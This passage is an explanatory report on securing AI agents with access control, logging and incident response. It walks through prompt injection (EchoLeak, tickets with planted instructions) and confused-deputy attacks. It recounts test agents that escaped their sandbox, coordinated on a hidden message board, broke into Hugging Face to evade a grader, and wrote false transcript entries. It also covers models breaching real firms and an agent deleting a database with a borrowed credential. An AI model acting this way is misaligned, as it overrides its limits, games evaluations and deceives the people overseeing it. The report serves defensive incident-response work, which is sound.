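# Access control, logging and incident response for AI agents connected to networks and critical systems

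## What do access control, logging and incident response assume, and which assumptions does an AI agent break?

Organisations protect sensitive computer systems mainly through access control, logging and incident response. Access control limits who may use a system and what each user may do there. Logging records what users and programs did. Incident response is the rehearsed procedure staff follow to detect a problem, stop it and restore the system. All three developed around people who give commands and programs that carry out fixed instructions. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to pursue a goal. It fits neither role well, because it runs as a program, under a program's account, but chooses actions that nobody specified in advance.

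### How the practices protect an ordinary service

A clerk in a company's refunds team signs in to the payments database with a password and a code from her phone, and the database confirms that she is who she claims to be. This is authentication. In the next step, authorization, the database looks up what her role permits, perhaps reading one customer's payments at a time and issuing refunds below a set amount, and refuses everything else. Programs sign in too. The program that writes invoices every night has a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person, and it proves its identity with a credential, in this case a secret key stored on its server. Under the rule of least privilege, a user or program gets only the access its task needs, so the invoicing account can read yesterday's payments and write invoices but cannot see card numbers.

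Every sign-in, query and change leaves an entry in an audit log, a protected record of who did what, when, and under whose authority. The company copies the entries to a separate store that neither the clerk nor the invoicing program can alter, and security staff run software there to search for odd patterns. Service accounts are easy to watch because they do the same things repeatedly. If the invoicing account has made the same four queries at two in the morning for three years, and one day at noon it requests the whole customer table, somebody has probably stolen the key. Staff then disable the account, issue a new key and use the log to work out what the thief read.

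The standard American reference for incident response comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical guidelines for government and industry. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), known as SP 800-61r3, defines a cybersecurity incident as either an occurrence that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of law, security policies or acceptable-use rules. It became final on 3 April 2025 (NIST, 2025), and organisations outside government may use it voluntarily.

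The 2012 edition presented incident response as a cycle of four phases. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were fairly rare then and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. They therefore organized the new edition around the six Functions of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general catalogue of security outcomes. NIST completed that framework in 2024, adding Govern to the five older Functions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026).

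| Phase in the 2012 edition | Functions in the 2025 edition | At the payments database |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Decide who may shut the database down; list the accounts that reach it; limit each one |
| Detection and analysis | Detect | Notice the query at noon and trace it to a stolen key |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover | Disable the account, replace the key, correct any altered records |
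| Post-incident activity | Improvement, a category within Identify | Move the key out of the file where the thief found it |

In the new edition, improvement runs alongside every other activity, so staff pass on lessons as soon as they learn them. Much of the advice concerns authority. An incident response policy should name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment, though leadership may keep that decision to itself where the service is critical. Many organisations write playbooks for common kinds of incident, which list the steps for staff to follow under pressure.

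### What an AI agent is, and the example of a water utility

Most agents are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot act on a network by itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its requests.

A run is a loop. The harness assembles an input for the model containing the goal, a description of each tool, and any information received so far. The model then produces a tool call, a request to take one action, such as running a command, querying a database or sending a message. The harness executes the call with the agent's credentials and adds the result to the input, and the model uses this longer input to produce the next call. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is finished or when something outside stops it. The trajectory is the full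 sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results in one run. Some agents also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. Because every action passes through the harness, an organisation can place a gateway there or further out on the network. A gateway is a checkpoint outside the agent that enforces rules on its tool calls or traffic.

The running example is an invented water utility that uses an AI agent, the utility agent, to maintain its network. One of the agent's tools reads network telemetry (traffic volumes, error counts and the status messages that routers send), another opens repair tickets for human technicians, and a third changes router and firewall settings. No tool controls a pump or valve, but some of the firewalls the agent can change separate the office network from the utility's operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The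 engineer on shift starts each run, and in doing so delegates part of her authority over the network to the agent. The outside company that built the model is the developer, and the utility is the deployer because it put the agent to work. If the agent accessed an equipment supplier's system, the supplier would be an affected party.

On an ordinary night in this illustration, telemetry shows that a link to a pumping station is losing data. The agent reads the error counts on the nearest router, finds one port failing, moves the traffic to a spare port, reads the counts again and opens a ticket to have a cable replaced. The model chose each step based on the result of the previous one, rather than following a sequence written by a programmer.

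### Three official documents

Governments have begun to issue advice on such systems. The oldest of the three most relevant documents is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other American and allied agencies issued for operators of critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* dates it to December 2025 and lists the FBI and the National Security Agency's AI centre among the issuers. The guidance is not binding.

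The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* followed in May 2026, co-written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It again consists of recommendations, for those who build, sell and run agents. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access, especially to critical systems. A utility that let an agent rewrite the firewalls in front of its pumps would go against this advice, though some operators will be tempted to do it.

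The newest guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices. It was published on 16 October, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to deployers.

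The phrase "super intelligence" in that title reflects an administrative change in terminology. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the order uses the existing legal definition of AI and leaves earlier documents unchanged. The term "SI agent" therefore means an AI agent and implies no particular level of ability.

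### Where the assumptions fail

An engineer can learn what the invoicing program will do by reading its code and testing it. Ordinary software can still behave unexpectedly, but only within the limits its code sets. An agent can respond to identical prompts with different actions, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding text and environment vary. The utility agent might respond to a congested link by opening a ticket on Monday and by sending the traffic through another firewall on Thursday. Testing before deployment therefore shows only some of what the agent might do. Incidents may also be hard to reproduce afterwards, as participants noted at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. An agent can also reach its goal by a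 route that its designers would have forbidden had they thought of it. The Australian-led guidance gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Whoever sets the utility agent's permissions has to plan for the worst action those permissions allow, because the agent's usual behaviour is a poor guide to what that action might be.

A database keeps commands apart from data. If a customer types "delete all records" into an address field, the database stores the words as an address. Attackers have found ways to get such text run as a command, but programmers can dependably prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately. Language models have no equally dependable separation. An agent's instructions, the telemetry and the results of its tools all reach the model as one text, and the model may follow a sentence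 in any of them as an order. In a prompt injection attack, somebody places text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The agencies describe phishing emails that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. At the water utility, an attacker would need only a place to write, such as the description field of a repair ticket, and a plausible line about disabling a firewall rule to restore service. The list of people who may sign in to the agent then no longer covers everyone who can direct it. The agencies recommend filtering and checking inputs, but claim only that this partly mitigates the problem.

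A valid login has always been imperfect evidence of honest purpose, because keys can be stolen and clerks can be dishonest. For service accounts it was still strong evidence, since the right key and the usual queries meant that the usual program was doing its normal work. An invented scenario in the Australian-led guidance shows how an AI agent weakens that inference. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with fewer rights manipulates into using its own. The audit log entries look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action. Replacing the key, which worked for the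 payments database, does not help here, because nobody stole the key and the new one would give the same misdirected agent the same access.

A security team may face an AI incident that involves no attacker. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, predicts in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* that at least 80% of unauthorized AI transactions will stem from internal breaches of company policy. The article gives no basis for the figure, which includes people's misuse and oversharing as well as misguided AI behaviour. It is therefore weak evidence of how often agents themselves break policy, though Porter's point that incidents can happen without an intruder does not depend on it.

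An ordinary program that lacks permission for something returns an error and stops, but an agent with a goal may try another way. Suppose a firewall blocks the utility agent from reading a router's error counts, but the agent can open an old configuration file that contains an administrator's password. It could use that password to reach its goal without any malice. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to design their controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security vendor's co-founder counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorized action by agents in training or testing that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. Many organisations live with small mistakes like the forgotten password because they assume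 an outsider would first have to get in, but the agent is already inside.

An AI agent can act too quickly for a person to review an alert and then decide what to do. If the utility agent makes one tool call every ten seconds, and the engineer on call needs fifteen minutes to reach her computer, the agent has made ninety calls before she reads the first. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from participants in the NIST workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. Large logs add to the delay. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe that long chains of reasoning and repetitive context lengthen an agent's logs and make the important entry harder to find. A monitor, meaning a program, model or person that examines the agent's activity for signs of harm, helps only if it can stop an action or if dangerous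 actions must wait for approval. Containment, which means halting the agent and cutting off its access, also involves more than it did for the payments database. An agent may hold open connections to several services, and disconnecting the machine it runs on may leave work running elsewhere.

### What carries over

Specialists place different emphasis on how much of the older practice still applies. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want organisations to handle agents within their existing security programmes. They reason that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, which run on the same hardware and networks and face many of the same threats. Almost all the prerequisites in their appendix would also suit the payments database, including least privilege, credentials that expire when a job ends, supply-chain checks, and regular tests of the incident response plan. NIST,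 NSA and CISA likewise attach Cybersecurity Framework references to their practices.

Others put more weight on the assumptions that AI breaks. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for the workshop, Robert Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through incidents, calls the four-phase cycle proven but says every phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an agent. According to NIST's own report on the event, as quoted by MeriTalk, traditional cycles "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI". Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, was more cautious and asked which actual incidents would justify new guidance. NIST has since decided to update SP 800-61 for attacks on AI systems and is considering a second part on misuse and malfunction.

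The two camps disagree less than they seem to. If the utility agent's account is limited to changing twelve named routers, that limit holds however the model reasons and whoever has tampered with its input, provided that the limit is enforced outside the agent and has no flaws. The same is true of a log that the agent cannot edit. But staff can no longer infer from these controls that a known account doing permitted things is probably doing what its owner wants. Much of the preparation is also familiar. In slides for the workshop, Saul (2026) asks organisations to catalogue every key and service account an AI system uses, document where a compromise could hide behind "normal" behaviour, and decide beforehand what they can isolate without halting production.

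### Control incidents

The second part of the definition in SP 800-61r3 does not require an attacker, but every example that Nelson and colleagues list under it begins with one. An agent that breaks its limits unprompted does not fit those examples well. NIST, NSA and CISA call this a control incident (they write "SI control incident"), which they define as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break explicit or implicit limits set by their operator, whether to define the task or to keep humans in oversight. If such an event was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen, the agencies call it a near-miss.

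A cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas a control incident originates with the AI system. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, had drawn a similar distinction at the NIST workshop between AI as the object of an incident and AI as its subject, though their second category also includes people who misuse a model on purpose. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident. Other control incidents fall outside the cyber domain, and the agencies' examples include unauthorized payments and the unauthorized movement of physical equipment.

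At the water utility, a thief who steals the agent's key and downloads maps of the network causes only a cybersecurity incident. If the agent is blocked by a firewall and uses the old administrator's password to switch off a rule, that is a control incident, and it also meets the older definition because it violates security policy. If the agent switches off the same rule because an attacker hid an instruction in a repair ticket, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not regard it primarily as a control incident. Some critics find this boundary too narrow. The word "significant" is also open to interpretation, and the agencies list severity scores among the subjects for future work.

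The firewall's log could contain the same line in the last two cases, listing the rule, the time of the change and the account that made it. The utility's staff would need the trajectory, including the text of the ticket the agent read before acting, to tell the two cases apart.

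## What has gone wrong when AI agents had access to live systems?

Incidents with AI agents have had three main causes: an outsider steers the agent through text it reads, the agent exceeds its task on its own initiative, or the agent makes a mistake while holding authority it should never have had. The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, a filter on incoming text does not stop an agent that breaks out of a test by itself. Several of the cases below have more than one cause.

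### An outsider steers the agent

Researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using the emails, documents and chats its user can open. An attacker only had to send the user an email, and the user did not have to open it or click on anything. If the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with genuine company material, and the model could follow instructions hidden in it. The instructions led it to put confidential text into a web address, which the user's browser then contacted automatically.

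Copilot had no more access than the user. The danger came from a single run combining a stranger's email, confidential files and a way to send data out. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links, but the researchers got past both. They reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers by the time it became public in June. Microsoft knew of no affected customers, so EchoLeak is evidence that such an attack can work, but there are no victim's logs to study. In a real attack, the file-access log would probably have recorded Copilot reading documents for an authorized user, which is routine.

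Attackers can use an agent's credentials without steering the agent. In August 2025, thieves stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a chat agent sold by Salesloft, and used them to reach Salesloft customers' data.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, although nobody had told them to. The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduced the summary of the company's later, more detailed timeline. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave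 an outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must exploit a given vulnerability in a program to obtain a hidden string, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Safety therefore depended heavily on keeping the agents isolated.

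Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agent could reach one shared service, Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran on its internal network so that agents could install what they needed. Artifactory could fetch material from the internet, which made it a possible way out of the sandbox. Many agents also used the same credential for it, so they could find traces of one another there.

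The water utility in the running illustration could make the same mistake. Its firewall might block the agent from the internet but let it download router software from an internal update server that can contact the internet. A flaw in that server would then give the agent a route to the internet that is not listed in its own permissions.

### Two months of warnings

The problems began well before July, during ordinary training. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, but the attempt failed and left a file in the store. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board, which OpenAI had not intended. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that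 time, according to OpenAI, an internal team observed both message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The run continued for another week, until the volume of activity made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July.

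Responders only then found the unauthorized administrator access. They took the store offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the paths the agents had exploited. When cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though responders had seen it in June.

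Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. In the most telling case, the June alert, the monitoring worked and the analysis was broadly right, but OpenAI then made the wrong decision. In its July repair, OpenAI also treated the incident mainly as a set of software flaws. It fixed the known ones, then gave the same models access to the same kind of shared service.

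### The break-in

Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. They soon had a new message board in another part of the store. On 9 July, an agent took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, which gave the agents a base outside OpenAI's network. The agents did not compromise Modal's own platform. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that had leaked into a public dataset and posted them on the message board for the other agents.

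Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return some of their own secrets while processing it. Agents ran their first command on one of those servers at 16:07 UTC that day. OpenAI calculates that they needed less than 13 hours to get from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that run as one system). They eventually ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and copied four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system.

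The agents did less damage to customers than this access would have allowed. They opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or the related benchmark CyberGym, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

Hugging Face used software with a language model to sort security signals, and detected the intrusion by connecting several that pointed to a compromise. It cut off the agents on 13 July, about two and a half days after they first took secrets from its servers. Much of the activity had taken place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts were slower before.

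OpenAI took longer. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had touched its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure, separately from the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents had read 956 secrets from a credential store, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool.

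The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced. OpenAI thus connected its agents to the intrusion nine days after they first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers and a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the test solutions. OpenAI likewise says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, give a different explanation. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected an automated scorer to read each transcript and reject any flag obtained improperly, a check that OpenAI had never implemented. They broke into Hugging Face partly to get around this check,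 and searched there mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

The explanation from Wijk and colleagues rests on better evidence about motive, since Hugging Face could see only what the agents did. It also fits the record of which tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks discussed. An agent that cannot solve a task by permitted means has more reason to try others, and OpenAI gave its agents an unusually long time to try.

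Training probably contributed as well. OpenAI reviewed past runs and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for using tools and systems outside their task, and that this behaviour had increased during a training run used to produce the model that led the attack. That model was an internal research prototype trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. About 95% of the agents involved ran on it, and about 5% ran on the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

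Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, but joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Some agents gave others assignments, and one sent hundreds of them. No outsider directed the agents, so the attack is a control incident in the sense that NIST, NSA and CISA use. The classification is slightly complicated because individual agents often acted on messages from other agents, much as they might follow an injected instruction in a repair ticket.

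### How reliable the records are

Hugging Face reconstructed events largely from logs it retrieved from the system the agents had used to launch their attack, which it matched against its own platform logs. Commercial AI models refused to analyze the logs because they contained real attack code, so the company ran an open model on its own machines.

On OpenAI's side, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, which showed one command when the agent had run another. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden false entries. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both claims can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts Wijk and colleagues received.

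The investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed the scope with them and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used free computing credits, which they estimated were worth about $400,000. Because the transcripts were long, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. They did not examine how OpenAI handled its alerts, so the account of the June decision comes from OpenAI alone, though a company has little reason to invent such a mistake.

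### Reconciling the published figures

The published figures seem to conflict because they count different things. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. The Hugging Face timeline refers to "the agent", probably because the company saw one shared launchpad from outside.

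The same timeline contains about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups. It includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher. Daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613. Of these actions, 4,914 took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had got into the company's servers, so at most about 12,700 of the recovered actions belong to the intrusion itself. The more than 70,000 items that Wijk and colleagues report are messages and files on the board, most of which were never actions against Hugging Face.

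The recovered actions span four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, including the time the agents spent preparing on the launchpad. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* puts the time inside Hugging Face at about two and a half days, which matches OpenAI's dates for the compromise, 11 to 13 July.

### Breaches in other tests

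OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its past cybersecurity evaluations, and it found that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, attributes the access to a misconfigured test. The models could reach the open internet from the test environment, which belonged to a third party. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment, but the environment was not isolated.

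Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype each had the job of attacking a fictional target but reached a real one instead. Mexico Business News reported in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* that the models mistakenly assumed everything around them was simulated. Paganini notes that the three models responded differently when evidence to the contrary emerged during the runs. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

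These incidents are hard to attribute to a single cause. The testers told the models to attack something and unknowingly gave them a connection to real targets, so much of the fault lay in access the models should not have had. But a model that continued despite signs that its target was real also exceeded its task.

The transcripts had contained evidence of a breach since the earliest incident in April, but Anthropic did not begin reviewing them until 23 July. It suspended its cyber evaluations that day and had found all three incidents by 24 July. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion.

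Models from Google and Meta also committed breaches in tests run by Irregular, a company that assesses the security risks of AI models. When an outside company runs the test, the developer depends on that company's network settings as well as its own, and the two have to agree beforehand who checks the isolation and who reads the records.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs and identified six affected ones, or roughly one in 23,500, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. These rates are not a reliable comparison of the models' safety because the models, tasks and types of incident differed. Anthropic was looking for breaches of real organisations, while an unsanctioned action can be much less serious.

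### A mistake with too much authority

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database and backups in April 2026. Most of what is known comes from its founder, Jer Crane. He was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine job in a test version of the company's system. The agent ran into a problem with a credential, found another in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took one request and, by Crane's account, nine seconds.

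PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete data. Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so the request deleted both. No human had to confirm the request. Railway later recovered the data, but PocketOS could not have counted on that.

The agent exceeded its task when it borrowed the credential, but unlike the agents at OpenAI, it did not have to find a flaw or get past a barrier. Railway received a valid credential and a request that the credential permitted, and its log would have looked much the same if Crane had deleted the volume himself. In the water utility illustration, the equivalent is an engineer giving the agent a password to restart one router, without realising that the same password can erase every router's settings and their saved copies.

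### How the cases compare

| Case | Access held | Control missing or failed | What the records showed | Who noticed, and after how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Whatever the user could read in Microsoft 365 | Filter for injected instructions; limits on outside links | No known attack to record | Outside researchers, before any known attack |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A shared package store, then leaked and stolen credentials | Isolation; the decision not to stop the run in June | Thousands of actions, with the agents' messages and reasoning; some entries false | Hugging Face within about two and a half days; OpenAI after nine |
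| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | An unintended internet connection | Network isolation in a third party's environment | Breaches visible in stored transcripts | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest; two of three victims had not noticed |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A credential that could delete data | Limits on the credential; separate backups; human confirmation | A valid credential and a permitted request | The company itself, within about a day |

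These cases are weak evidence of how often deployed agents cause harm, because most took place in cybersecurity tests, where developers deliberately remove safeguards and ask models to attack systems. Agents may behave very differently in deployment. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions OpenAI uses in its products. The result is preliminary, and it favours OpenAI's own products. The PocketOS case shows that a commercial product can also cause serious damage, without an attack or unusual skill.

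The known cases are those that somebody looked for and chose to publish. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and two of the three victims Anthropic found might otherwise never have known. Other organisations may have similar evidence in records that nobody has read. Publicity also encourages developers to search for and report incidents, so disclosures could rise even if incidents do not. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had come forward, Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

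Independent investigators have answered only some of the questions about causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs produced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes address it. Wijk and colleagues did not cover those questions in their six days at OpenAI. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

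Surveys cover incidents outside the developers' tests, but their evidence is weaker. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported in 2026 that 65% of organisations had experienced at least one incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The survey had 418 responses from IT and security professionals, and its sponsor, Token Security, sells products for controlling agents' access. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but the more serious uncertainty is about who chose to answer and what they counted as an incident. An organisation could be in the 65% because an agent exposed one internal file or because an agent erased a database. The figure also does not give a rate per agent, since a company with a thousand agents and one incident counts the same as a company whose only agent failed every week.

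## Whose identity and authority should an agent use?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's data used one of the company's own credentials. Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide what name will appear in other systems' logs for its actions and whose permissions it will use. In practice, the agent uses a person's login, shares a service account with other programs, or has its own identity and acts with authority delegated by a person.

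### What each arrangement leaves in the log

Suppose that a firewall rule disappears one night at the invented water utility, and an investigator starts from the firewall's log.

| Arrangement | Name in the log | What the investigator can attribute | What stays unknown | What staff must disable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Engineer 17 | The change used the engineer's permissions | Whether she or the agent made it | The engineer's own access |
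| Shared service account | network-maintenance | Somebody or something with the account's key made the change | Which program or person, and at whose request | Every program that uses the account |
| Own identity, delegated authority | Agent run 8790, acting for engineer 17 | The run that made the change, and the person whose authority it used | Whether she asked for the change, a ticket's text prompted it, or the model chose it | One agent, or one run |

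People lend agents their logins because it is quick. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026 on agents and identity, warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who performed an action so that the person cannot credibly deny it. The engineer in the illustration also cannot prove that she did not delete the rule. Her login also gives the agent access to her email and everything else she can reach, none of which the repair requires. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles, MeriTalk reported.

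An agent's actions are harder to trace when it uses a shared account, and the account often lets it do more. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant whose job was to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. If such an assistant holds a shared administrator's account, the change goes through and looks legitimate. The log shows the account, but not who wanted the access or whether anybody approved it. The test is one practitioner's anecdote, but any agent using a shared account would leave the same gap in the log.

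According to NIST, companies and identity vendors agreed that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. All of these need upkeep. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on an industry group that tried to extend its catalogue of identity risks to agents but ended up writing a separate one. The new list includes identities that outlive their agents, unused credentials that a thief could exploit, and agents whose abilities grow while nobody reviews their permissions. Organisations can also make many copies of an agent, so it may be unclear what its name refers to. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. The water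 utility could do both by giving the agent a permanent name and each run a new number.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in a 1988 article about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing file. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

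The compiler held permissions from two sources, its own and the user's, and could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that combines the name of a thing with permission to use it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file.

An agent is more exposed than the compiler was because it may take both the target and the action from any text it reads. The compiler took a file name from one known place, where a programmer could add a check.

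Delegation removes part of the problem. If a junior technician asks the utility agent to open a port in the firewall, and the agent acts only with the technician's permissions, the firewall rejects the request. But when the agent is working for the engineer, text injected into a ticket can exploit all the access she has delegated, as the EchoLeak email could exploit a Copilot user's access. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST holds that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, access rules kept separate from the agent's own choices, and access decisions that come out the same way every time.

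### Delegation step by step

A token is a signed message that a service accepts as proof of permission. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, describes how a program can obtain one from an authorization server, so that the user does not have to give the program her password. An extension from 2020, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), allows a program to trade tokens it already holds for a new one that suits the next task. At the water utility, the exchange could work like this:

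1. The engineer signs in and starts a run. The harness receives a token that represents her, which the standard calls the subject token.
2. The harness obtains a second token that represents the agent, the actor token.
3. The harness sends both to the authorization server and requests permission to read router 7 and to move traffic between its ports.
4. The server verifies both tokens. It then checks the utility's rules on whether this agent may act for this engineer, and for what purposes, and leaves out any permission that either of them lacks.
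5. The server signs a new token and returns it.
6. The harness attaches the new token to each tool call. A gateway in front of the routers checks the signature, expiry, intended recipient and scope, and records both names in its log.

In this illustration, the new token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "utility-login",
  "aud": "router-gateway",
  "sub": "engineer-17",
  "act": { "sub": "network-agent/run-8842" },
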